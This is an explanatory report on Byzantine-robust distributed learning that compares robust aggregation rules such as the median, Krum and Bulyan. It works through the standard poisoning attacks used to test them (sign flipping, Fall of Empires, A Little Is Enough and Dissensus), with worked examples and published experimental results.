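# Omniscient attackers in Byzantine-robust learning: sign flipping, Fall of Empires, A Little Is Enough and Dissensus

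## Distributed training, robust aggregation and the omniscient attacker

Byzantine-robust learning studies how a group of computers can train one machine-learning model together when some of them send false information. The computers may be machines in a data centre, phones that hold their owners' private data, or sensors spread over a region. Each works on its own data and shares only its results, which nobody else can directly check. Faulty hardware can spoil the shared model by accident, and an intruder who controls a few machines can do it on purpose. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, and it covers both cases because a Byzantine participant may do anything.

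The usual defence is to replace the average of the contributions with a statistic that resists outliers, such as a median. Researchers test these defences by attacking them, and four attacks have become standard: sign flipping, Fall of Empires, A Little Is Enough and Dissensus. In most experiments the attacker is omniscient, meaning it sees what the honest participants have computed before deciding what to send.

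Papers in this field use different terms and symbols for the same things. In this report, a client is a participant in the training, n is the number of clients, f is the number of Byzantine clients, and the remaining n − f are honest. An update is what a client sends in a round, usually a long list of numbers.

### One round of training

Most of the literature starts from synchronous stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a central server. A model is a vector x of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves x in small steps in the opposite direction.

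A round runs as follows. The server sends the current parameters to every client. Each honest client draws a random sample of its data, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample, and sends it back. The server waits for all the updates, combines them into one vector, and moves the parameters:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Here xₜ is the parameter vector in round t, γₜ is the learning rate (step size), vᵢ is the update from client i, and F is the aggregation rule, the function that turns n updates into one. In some systems the clients train for a while on their own and send back whole parameter vectors, but F combines these in the same way.

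When every client is honest, F is normally the plain average. The clients' samples differ, so their gradients scatter around the true one, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. It also gives complete control to any single client that lies. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Suppose an attacker wants the server to end up with some vector u. The attacker's client adds up everyone else's updates and sends

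vₙ = n·u − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

after which the average equals u exactly. Take six honest clients that send the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 4. A seventh client that wants an average of −4, so that the model moves backwards, sends 7 × (−4) − 24 = −52. The proof covers every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients does not help unless the server already knows whom to ignore.

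Cruder versions work too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *RSA* that the Byzantine client can send an infinite value, or it can send the negative of the sum of all the other gradients, which leaves the server with zero and stops the training. But a −52 stands out among numbers between 1 and 9, and robust aggregation depends on malicious values standing out.

### The aggregation rules

We can illustrate the other rules with the same six honest numbers and a Byzantine client that sends 100. The plain average of the seven numbers is 17.7, far from the honest mean of 4.

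The coordinate-wise median treats each entry of the vectors separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define its k-th entry as

medₖ = median{(v₁)ₖ, …, (vₙ)ₖ}

For the seven numbers it is 4, and it would still be 4 if the attacker had sent a million.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues define alongside it, also handles one entry at a time. The server sorts the n values, discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β, and averages the rest:

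trmeanₖ = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ (vᵢ)ₖ, summed over the values that remain

With one value cut from each end, the example leaves 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, whose mean is 4.6. The name "trimmed mean" is ambiguous. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists three variants: the one just described, one that averages the n − f values nearest the median, and one that averages the n − 2f nearest. On the same numbers, the second and third give 4 and 3.

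The geometric median looks at whole vectors. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to the updates:

GM = the z that minimises Σ αᵢ ‖z − vᵢ‖

where αᵢ is the weight of client i and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. In one dimension with equal weights it coincides with the median, so the example gives 4 again. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, showed how to approximate it with a handful of ordinary averages. This matters in systems whose cryptography hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their average.

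Krum, from the same paper by Blanchard and colleagues, outputs one of the updates it receives. Each update gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates vⱼ closest to vᵢ

and the update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. The rule needs 2f + 2 < n. With n = 7 and f = 1 there are four neighbours to count. The number 3 scores 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, the numbers 2 and 4 score 15 each, the honest outlier 9 scores 126, and the attacker's 100 scores almost 36,000. Krum returns 3.

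Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues show, two attackers working together can defeat a rule that uses all the distances. Suppose the server picked the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is always the one closest to the overall average. Now add an eighth client, also Byzantine, which sends 17.7, the average of the other seven. The overall average stays at 17.7, so the server picks the eighth client's update. The first attacker has moved the average away from the honest updates, and the second has submitted that average. Krum's scores ignore the first attacker's distant update, so this attack fails. A common extension, MultiKrum, averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping one.

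Bulyan addresses a different weakness, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. They observed that in a model with d parameters, two honest updates usually differ a little in every coordinate, and these small differences add up to a Euclidean distance of order √d. An attacker can concentrate the same distance in a single coordinate, so a false update with one enormous entry may be no farther away than an honest one, and a rule that uses only distances can select it. To prevent this, the server first applies a base rule, such as Krum or the geometric median, repeatedly, each time setting aside the update closest to the rule's output for the second stage, until it has n − 2f of them. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. The procedure needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so the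 attackers must make up less than a quarter of the clients.

Seven clients with one attacker just meet that condition. With the geometric median as the base rule, the first stage selects 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Their median is 4, the three values closest to it are 3, 4 and 5, and the output is 4.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced nearest neighbour mixing, a step that often comes before any of these rules. The server replaces every update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then aggregates the results.

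### What the rules guarantee

None of these rules recovers the honest mean exactly. What they offer is a limit on how far the attacker can push the result. Allouah and colleagues put this in the form that most later work uses. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

where v̄ is the honest mean and the sum runs over the honest clients. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold whatever the f Byzantine clients send, and for every possible choice of which clients are honest, because the server cannot tell them apart. A smaller κ is better.

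There is a floor under κ. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For 25 clients that floor is 0.04 with one Byzantine client, 0.33 with five, and 12 with twelve. At half or more no guarantee is possible at all, since a false majority can present itself as the honest one. Ignoring constant factors, Allouah and colleagues give these coefficients:

- trimmed mean: (f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))
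- coordinate-wise median and geometric median: (1 + f/(n − 2f))²
- Krum: 1 + f/(n − 2f)

When f is small, the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero along with the floor, while the other three stay near one. Krum's stays high because its output is a single client's update, with all of that client's sampling error, even when nobody is attacking. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the best possible κ for each rule and proves a lower bound for Krum. With 100 clients, one of them Byzantine, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98, while the floor is about 0.01. The paper also gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Krum and long after practitioners had come to prefer MultiKrum.

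A bound in terms of honest variance is only as good as the honest updates are alike, and this is the assumption on which the whole approach leans. The early papers make it in its strongest form: every client draws its data independently from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only by sampling noise. Even then there is a price. Yin and colleagues show that if each client holds N data points, then for a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss no algorithm can bring the error in the learned parameters below the order of

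(1/√N) · (f/n + 1/√n)

The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error, and f/n is what the Byzantine clients cost.

Real clients hold different kinds of data, such as the different photographs on each person's phone. This is called heterogeneity, and it can make an honest client's update hard to distinguish from an attack. Allouah and colleagues model it with G², an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' true gradients. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient norm below the order of (f/n) · G², even with more data per client.

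The original guarantee for Krum, that the aggregate points on average in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, had a further, demanding condition. Blanchard and colleagues could prove the guarantee only when the honest updates' typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, is smaller than the true gradient's length. For 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, their formula puts the factor at about 59. Gradients shrink near the end of training but the noise does not, so the condition eventually fails. A bound on the aggregate's distance from the true gradient still holds, but it allows the aggregate to point the wrong way, and Fall of Empires exploits this.

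### Training without a server

Some systems have no server. Each client keeps its own copy of the model, talks only to its neighbours in a communication network, and tries to bring its copy into line with theirs. The basic step is gossip averaging. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write it as

xᵢ(t+1) = Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), summed over all clients j

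where xᵢ(t) is client i's model at step t and Wᵢⱼ is a mixing weight, the share that client i gives to client j's model. The weights are never negative, and they are positive only for the client itself and its neighbours. Each client's weights add up to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. Clients can set such weights using only local information. If everyone is honest and the network is connected, repeated gossip brings all the copies to the average of the starting models. In training, each client takes a gradient step on its own data and then a gossip step.

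Suppose a client's model is the single number 2 and its two neighbours hold 4 and 6. The client gives its own model weight ½ and each neighbour's weight ¼, so its new model is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. If the neighbour that holds 6 is Byzantine and wants the result to be −10, it sends −48. Plain gossip is a weighted sum, so one bad neighbour controls the outcome just as one bad client controls a server's average. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) notes that the damage then spreads, because the poisoned client passes its model on.

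The obvious repair is for each client to apply a median or trimmed mean to the models it receives. A client has one advantage over a server, however: it can trust its own model. ClippedGossip, the rule that He and colleagues propose, uses that model as an anchor and limits how far any neighbour can pull:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) + Clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ))

Clip leaves a difference unchanged if its length is at most τᵢ and otherwise shortens it to length τᵢ. With τᵢ = 3, the client in the example keeps the honest neighbour's difference of +2 and cuts the attacker's −50 to −3, so it moves from 2 to 1.75. Gaucher and colleagues generalise this by having a client apply a robust rule to the differences between its own model and its neighbours' models, then move by the result.

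The number of Byzantine clients, f, is a much less useful measure of the attacker's strength in this setting, because a single Byzantine client with heavily weighted links to everyone can affect the whole network, while many with very small weights can do almost nothing. Both research groups therefore measure the attacker by the Byzantine weight around each honest client, the sum of Wᵢⱼ over its Byzantine neighbours. They also require the honest clients to remain connected to one another when the Byzantine ones are removed, since otherwise some honest clients would have no reliable path between them.

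### The attacker's powers

In these papers, a single attacker usually controls all f Byzantine clients, and the definitions of what it may do agree closely.

An omniscient attacker knows the honest updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the fullest description, in which the adversary knows the data and code of the server and every client, and everything sent over any communication channel. Their attack depends as much on timing as on this knowledge, because the adversary composes the false gradients only after reading the honest ones. An attacker with less access can sometimes do nearly as well. When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, Baruch and colleagues estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates from the corrupted clients' data alone.

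Because the attacker knows the aggregation rule, it can compute what the server would do with a candidate update before sending it. It can then enlarge the update to just below the size at which the rule would reject it. El Mhamdi and colleagues choose the size of their poisoned coordinate this way.

The omniscient attacker's clients collude by agreeing on what each will send, as did the two clients that beat the sum-of-squared-distances rule. A simpler form of collusion is for all f clients to send the same vector. Each then has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its score under Krum.

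A Byzantine client may send the server anything. Pillutla and colleagues rank corruptions by the power they require. The weakest attacker alters a client's training data once, before training begins, and the client then computes honestly. A stronger attacker alters the data in every round in response to the current model, and a still stronger one skips the computation and sends any vector it chooses. The Byzantine model includes all of these, as well as silence, which the server in Blanchard and colleagues' setup treats as a vector of zeros. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) also allows the set of Byzantine clients to change from round to round, which makes repeat offenders harder to identify.

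Without a server, the attacker can also send a different vector to each neighbour, which is called equivocation. A client that reports to one server sends only one message per round. Equivocation makes the attacker considerably stronger, and both He and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues allow it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the adversary as omniscient but "not omnipotent". It cannot change the state of the server or of an honest client, impersonate an honest client, or delay messages. In the serverless version, it can read the messages honest clients send each other but cannot alter them. The model also covers an intruder who tampers with the line between a client and the server, by counting that client as Byzantine. The server is assumed to be honest. The number or weight of Byzantine clients is fixed in advance, so the model excludes Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates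 new clients at will.

### Why theory assumes the worst case

An attacker who reads every message in the system sounds far-fetched, and the 2026 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* objects that assuming one yields overly pessimistic guarantees and often forces very cautious learning rates. Theorists keep the assumption because malicious behavior, unlike honest sampling noise, has no probability distribution to average over. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore take expectations over the honest clients' random samples and the worst case over everything the Byzantine clients do, as they think any safety-critical analysis should.

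A bound proved against an attacker who knows all the updates and the aggregation rule also holds against every weaker opponent, including a broken memory chip or an attacker who knows only half the updates. The defender therefore does not have to guess what the attacker has found out, or rely on keeping the rule secret. However, a defence that stops an ignorant attacker may fail against an informed one.

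### The four attacks

The four standard attacks use these powers to very different degrees. Sign flipping barely uses them. In the version used in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026), each Byzantine client computes its own gradient correctly and sends the negative. Fall of Empires, from Xie and colleagues, which many papers call inner product manipulation (IPM), sends a negative multiple of the honest mean. A Little Is Enough (ALIE), from Baruch and colleagues, shifts the honest mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate. Dissensus, from He and colleagues, applies only to networks without a server and pushes each honest client away from its honest neighbours. The three server attacks are still in regular use. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*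 (2026) runs all of them with an attacker who knows every client's data.

In the table, v̄ is the honest mean and σ the honest spread. The numbers ε, z and εᵢ set the attack strength.

| Attack | Knowledge it needs | What a Byzantine client sends | Original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Its own gradient | −vⱼ, its own gradient reversed | Server, no particular rule |
| Fall of Empires (FOE, IPM) | The honest mean | −ε · v̄ | Server with coordinate-wise median or Krum |
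| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | The honest mean and spread, or estimates of them from the Byzantine clients' own data | v̄ − z·σ or v̄ + z·σ, coordinate by coordinate | Server with trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan; clients with similar data |
| Dissensus | The models of the target and its honest neighbours, and the mixing weights | To client i: xᵢ − εᵢ · (Σ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ) over honest neighbours k) / (Σ Wᵢⱼ over Byzantine neighbours j) | No server, gossip averaging |

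## Sign flipping: sending the gradient backwards

Sign flipping is the simplest of the four attacks, and a single client can carry it out alone. Byzantine client j sends its own gradient vⱼ, reversed and sometimes enlarged:

−ε · vⱼ

where ε is the attack strength. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tests the attack with malicious clients that act independently. Bad luck could produce the same update, and Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, treat inverted gradients as a model of network faults.

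The name "sign flipping" covers several attacks. With ε = 1, the client only reverses its gradient. Li and colleagues use ε = 4 in their RSA experiments, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta use ε = 10 in *Zeno++* (2019). In an omniscient version, all the Byzantine clients send the honest mean with its sign reversed, which is Fall of Empires at strength 1. In a delayed variant from *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, they behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) lists reversing a client's gradient ("SignFlip") and reversing its model update ("UpdateFlip") as separate attacks. The origin of sign flipping is also unclear. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library of attacks and defences, credits *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* by Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues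 (2020), while Xie and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Damaskinos and colleagues.

### The effect on a plain average

Take 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and suppose that all 25 would have computed roughly the same gradient g. The average is then

(20·g − 5·ε·g) / 25 = (0.8 − 0.2·ε) · g

With ε = 1, the model still moves in the right direction, but its step is only 0.6 times the honest step. With ε = 4, the honest and Byzantine contributions cancel and training stops. Any larger ε moves the model backwards, and at ε = 10 the backward step is 1.2 times the honest step. The critical strength is (n − f)/f, the number of honest clients per Byzantine client. This exceeds 1 whenever honest clients are in the majority, so a flip at strength 1 can then slow an average but not reverse it.

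The RSA experiments include one case at the critical strength and one beyond it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 20 clients. When 4 were Byzantine, their enlarged, reversed gradients cancelled the 16 honest ones on average. When 8 were Byzantine, the sum was 12 − 32 = −20 times the gradient, so plain averaging trained the model in reverse at full speed. Plain averaging failed in both cases. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and RSA performed about equally well, with the coordinate-wise median slightly behind. In RSA, each client sends its own copy of the model, and the server moves each of its parameters by a fixed amount towards each client's value, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying a false value by four.

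The arithmetic is only a guide, because it assumes that the Byzantine clients' gradients would have matched the honest ones. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), 40 of 100 clients flip their updates with ε = 1.1. The formula predicts an average step 0.16 times the honest one and in the same direction, but training with plain averaging diverged.

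### What distance can detect

Krum and the other distance-based rules have to recognise a flipped update by how far it lies from the rest, and that depends on the sampling noise as much as on ε. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each client's noise has a typical length of 10, independent of the other clients' noise. Only noise separates two honest updates, so their squared distance averages 10² + 10² = 200. Between an honest update and a flipped one it averages

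(1 + ε)² + (1 + ε²) · 100

where the first term comes from the reversed direction and the second from the noise. For 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, this gives:

| What each Byzantine client sends | Average of all updates, as a share of the honest step | Typical distance from an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gradient, unaltered | 1 | 14.1 |
| −0.6 times its own gradient | 0.68 | 11.8 |
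| −1 times its own gradient | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| −4 times its own gradient | 0 | 41.5 |
| −10 times its own gradient | −1.2 | 101.1 |
| −1 times the honest mean | 0.6 | 10.9 |

At ε = 10, the false updates lie about seven times as far away as honest ones, and a distance-based rule will discard them. Nearly all of that distance comes from enlarged noise rather than the reversed direction. At ε = 1, the noise is no larger than in an honest update, and the flipped update is only about 1% farther away. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) call the plain flip difficult to detect and note that a multiplying factor does more harm but makes the attacker easier to remove.

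At strengths below 1, a flipped update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, because shrinking an update also shrinks its noise. The reversed honest mean is closer still, because averaging has removed most of its noise. This changes if clients use large batches of data, which reduce the noise in honest updates. With noise of length 1 instead of 10, two honest updates are typically 1.4 apart, while a flipped update is 2.4 from an honest one, which makes it much easier to detect.

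### Krum, the geometric median and a filter with memory

Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed in 2020 how badly the established rules could do in the noisy case. They trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Four of the 10 clients were Byzantine, and each client computed its gradient from only 10 images at a time. Training ran for 140 passes over the data, and the reported accuracies are the best from three learning rates. With only the honest gradients, the network reached 91.7% accuracy.

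| Rule | Accuracy at ε = 1 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 57.0% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| Geometric median | 59.7% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22.0% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Zeno | 22.4% | 33.4% | 74.5% |
| SafeguardSGD | 92.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% |

The plain average reached 81.4% at ε = 1. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, it reached 38.3%, compared with about 11% for Krum and 10% for the geometric median.

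This is largely because Krum chooses an update by its distances to the others. When those distances don't separate flipped updates from honest ones, Krum's choice is close to random, and with 4 Byzantine clients in 10 it picks a flipped update about 40% of the time. Its expected step is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the honest one, the same as the plain average's. But Krum's step keeps all the noise of the one update it picks, while averaging ten updates cuts the noise by a factor of about three.

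At ε = 0.6, Krum selects flipped updates over honest ones. With the noise assumed above, the squared distance is about 72 between two flipped updates, 139 between a flipped and an honest one, and 200 between two honest ones. Krum scores each client here by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, which gives about 355 for a Byzantine client and 554 for an honest one, and it selects the update with the lowest score. This fits the measured accuracy of 12.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

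The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older rules. Krum is not designed to handle four attackers in ten, and with three its accuracy at ε = 1 rose to 70.9%. The "geometric median" in these tests is the received update closest to the others, so like Krum it passes on a single client's noise. The coordinate-wise median stayed below 32% under every attack tested, including mild ones, so sign flipping probably contributed little to its low accuracy of 22%.

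SafeguardSGD, the rule that Allen-Zhu and colleagues propose, gives the server a memory. It works as follows:

1. The server keeps a running sum of each client's updates over a window of many rounds.
2. It picks as its reference a client whose sum lies close to those of more than half of the clients.
3. It permanently excludes any client whose sum is too far from the reference.
4. It averages the current updates of the clients that remain.

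Summing helps because noise partly cancels over time, while a consistent reversal keeps adding up. Over t rounds, the distance between two honest sums grows in proportion to √t, while the distance between an honest and a flipped sum eventually grows in proportion to t. In the example with noise of length 10, the two distances differ by about 1% after one round, but after 150 rounds they are typically 173 and 346, if the gradient has kept its direction.

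In the experiment, the server identified all four attackers within 150 rounds, less than a third of one pass over the data. At round 150 on CIFAR-10, the honest clients' sums were at most 6.9 from the reference, while a Byzantine client's sum could be more than 11 away.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose ε = 0.6 to stay below this threshold, and the server caught none of the attackers. Accuracy still fell only to 89.3%, because a filter that excludes nobody computes a plain average, and at that strength the average keeps 0.36 of the honest step. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 68% to 60%. At ε = 0.7, the server caught some of the attackers in most runs.

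The method depends on each client keeping the same identity, at least within a window, and on honest clients having similar data. If honest clients had different true gradients, their sums would also drift apart in proportion to t, and the server might exclude them. The theory assumes that every honest client's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient.

Krum also performs poorly when clients hold different data. Cambus and colleagues gave each of 10 clients at most two of the ten handwritten digits and had two clients flip their gradients. Krum reached 30% accuracy and MultiKrum 39%, while the best rule based on the geometric median exceeded 57%. They attribute most of the problem to heterogeneity, because the gradients of one client (Krum) or three (MultiKrum) cannot represent those of all clients.

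### Checking the direction directly

A server with some data of its own can test whether an update lowers the loss. Zeno, from an earlier paper by Xie and colleagues, scores updates this way and averages the best ones. It failed in the experiment above because it tested updates on only 10 images, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude is too few to tell whether a noisy gradient has been reversed.

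Zeno++ adapts Zeno to asynchronous training, where the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and has no others to compare it with. The server computes a gradient on 128 images from its own set of 2,500, rescales each incoming update to the length of that gradient, and accepts the update only if it points in a sufficiently similar direction. Rescaling undoes any enlargement, so an attack with ε = 10 does no more harm than one with ε = 1.

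Xie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 4 and then 8 Byzantine clients out of 10. Zeno++ made progress even with 8, but it rejected about half of the honest gradients. Kardam, the only earlier defence for this setting, rejected all the Byzantine gradients and nearly 99% of the honest ones, and did worse than training on the server's images alone. Kardam assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine, so both tests included more Byzantine clients than it was designed to handle.

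### Voting on signs

A different defence removes the attacker's control over the size of the gradient it sends. In signSGD with majority vote, each client sends only the sign of each coordinate of its gradient, +1 or −1. The server takes a majority vote in every coordinate and moves the model one fixed step in the winning direction. Bernstein and colleagues designed the method mainly to save communication, which it cuts by a factor of 32, but it also limits each client to one vote per coordinate.

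"signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant" proves that majority voting on gradient signs converges when fewer than half of the clients are "blind" adversaries, which must decide how to distort their gradients before seeing them. Sign flippers belong to this class. The proof assumes that the noise in each coordinate is symmetric with a single peak, which makes an honest client more likely than not to get the sign right. Without that assumption, voting can fail even with no attacker present. For example, if a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, its mean is 4.1, but about nine votes in ten are negative.

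*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to omniscient attackers, who here know even the true gradient. Because clients can send only signs, these attackers can change only the number of wrong votes. They therefore do the most damage in any round when every Byzantine client votes against the true sign in every coordinate.

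This leaves the honest clients to win the vote by themselves. Let p be the probability that an honest client gets a given sign right. The expected number of correct votes is (n − f)·p, which has to exceed n/2. Rearranging gives

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest clients are perfect (p = 1), the system tolerates any share of attackers below half. With 25 clients, it tolerates 8 attackers if p = 0.75 and only 4 if p = 0.6. Akoun and Meyer (2022) had derived the same threshold in *SignSGD* three years earlier, without assuming symmetric noise.

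The bound shows what the attackers gain from knowing the true gradient. If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and each client's own gradient has the correct sign with probability p = 0.6, the 20 honest clients cast 12 correct votes on average. Blind flippers reverse their own noisy gradients, so they vote correctly the 40% of the time that their gradients have the wrong sign. This adds 2 correct votes on average, bringing the total to 14 of 25, a majority. Omniscient attackers always vote for the wrong sign, which leaves the correct sign with 12 votes on average, too few to win.

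Even below the threshold, the vote can go wrong by chance. Mengoli and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong result in one coordinate by

(1/(2√n)) · √((1 − f/n)·p·(1 − p)) / ((1 − f/n)·p − ½)

For 25 clients, 5 attackers and p = 0.75, the bound is 0.39, while the exact probability is about 0.10. The bound is loose, but it shows that the risk shrinks as the number of clients grows.

However, gradients become small compared with the noise late in training, so p falls towards ½ and the tolerable share of attackers falls towards zero. For a coordinate whose true gradient is a tenth of its noise, Bernstein and colleagues' assumptions guarantee only p ≈ 0.53, which is enough to tolerate one attacker in every 25 workers. Larger batches raise p, and the convergence theorem requires batches as large as the total number of rounds.

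Mengoli and colleagues saw the same dependence on batch size when they trained a digit classifier with 27 clients. With batches of 64 images, training failed once more than 33% of the clients were Byzantine. With 256 it failed at 48%, and with 512 it still worked at 48%. The attackers were weaker than those in the theorem because they estimated the true signs by a vote among their own gradients. Mengoli and colleagues ran each setting only once.

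Momentum, in which each client votes with a running average of its recent gradients, also reduces the noise. In Akoun and Meyer's tests on handwritten digits, signSGD lost accuracy once more than 30% of the clients were Byzantine, while the version with momentum stayed close to ordinary SGD's accuracy with nearly half of them Byzantine. The attackers in these tests saw the honest votes but tried to force ties, which leave a coordinate unchanged. They therefore did less damage than attackers who reverse the outcome on every coordinate they can.

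## Fall of Empires: making the aggregate point the wrong way

A sign flipper reverses its own gradient, noise included. In Fall of Empires, every Byzantine client sends the same reversed copy of the honest mean:

−ε · v̄

Xie and colleagues used this attack in 2019 to break the coordinate-wise median and Krum. They recommend a large ε against the median. Krum can be broken with a small ε such as 0.1, which makes each false update a tenth as long as the honest mean.

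Some papers write the attack strength differently. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the Byzantine clients send (1 − ζ) · v̄ with ζ = 1.1, which is −0.1 · v̄, or ε = 0.1. In general ε = ζ − 1, so ζ = 1 gives a vector of zeros and ζ = 2 gives a full reversal.

### Distance and direction

If the server moves the model a small step γ against an aggregate u, the loss changes by about −γ · ⟨g, u⟩, where g is the true gradient and ⟨g, u⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The loss falls when the inner product is positive, which means the angle between g and u is less than 90 degrees. The loss rises when the inner product is negative, no matter how close u is to g.

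Most robustness proofs limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean or true gradient. Suppose a rule guarantees that the aggregate u lies within a distance r of the gradient g. If g is longer than r, every vector within that distance has a positive inner product with g, so the guarantee protects training. If g is shorter than r, the guarantee allows u = −ε · g for any ε with (1 + ε)‖g‖ ≤ r. With r = 0.5, a gradient of length 2 is safe, but once its length has shrunk to 0.2, the aggregate may be −1.5 times the gradient without breaking the guarantee. The distance r does not shrink with the gradient because it depends on the noise in the honest updates.

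Xie and colleagues therefore propose a different definition of tolerance. If all honest updates have the same expected value g, a rule F is tolerant when, whatever the Byzantine clients send,

⟨g, E[F(v₁, …, vₙ)]⟩ ≥ 0

where E is the average over the honest clients' random samples. They do not dispute the earlier proofs, only whether a bounded distance is enough to secure training.

The contrast with earlier work is less sharp than this suggests, because Krum's original guarantee already concerned the aggregate's direction. Guerraoui and colleagues state it as

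⟨g, E[F(v₁, …, vₙ)]⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees. This is stricter than the new definition, but it holds only while the noise is small compared with the gradient. Guerraoui and colleagues show that no rule can meet this requirement throughout training if honest clients add random noise to their gradients to protect their data. They prove a weaker result instead, in which the noise condition has to hold only while the gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then brings the gradient down to about η, with no assurance about what happens below it.

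The new definition has a gap of its own. A rule that always returns zero satisfies it, although the model never learns anything.

### Dragging the median to one side

Xie and colleagues illustrate the attack on the median with five numbers. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. In order, the values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1 and the model moves the wrong way.

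The median is one of the honest values and is only 0.2 from the honest mean. Its squared error is 0.04, which is 1.5 times the variance of the honest values (about 0.027). With two attackers among five clients, no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f) = 2, so even the best possible distance guarantee would allow this result.

Their first theorem generalises the example to the largest minority of attackers, n = 2f + 1. It requires every coordinate of the true gradient to satisfy

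|gₖ| < σ / √(n − f − 1)

where σ is a lower limit on the standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate. Under this condition, the theorem states, some set of Byzantine updates gives the median a negative expected inner product with g.

The proof treats each coordinate separately. If the true gradient is positive there, all f attackers send values below the smallest honest one. The median is the (f + 1)-th value in order, which is now the smallest honest value. A standard result in statistics shows that the expected smallest honest value is at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the mean. If the mean is smaller than that, the expected median is negative. If the true gradient is negative, the attackers send values above the largest honest one instead.

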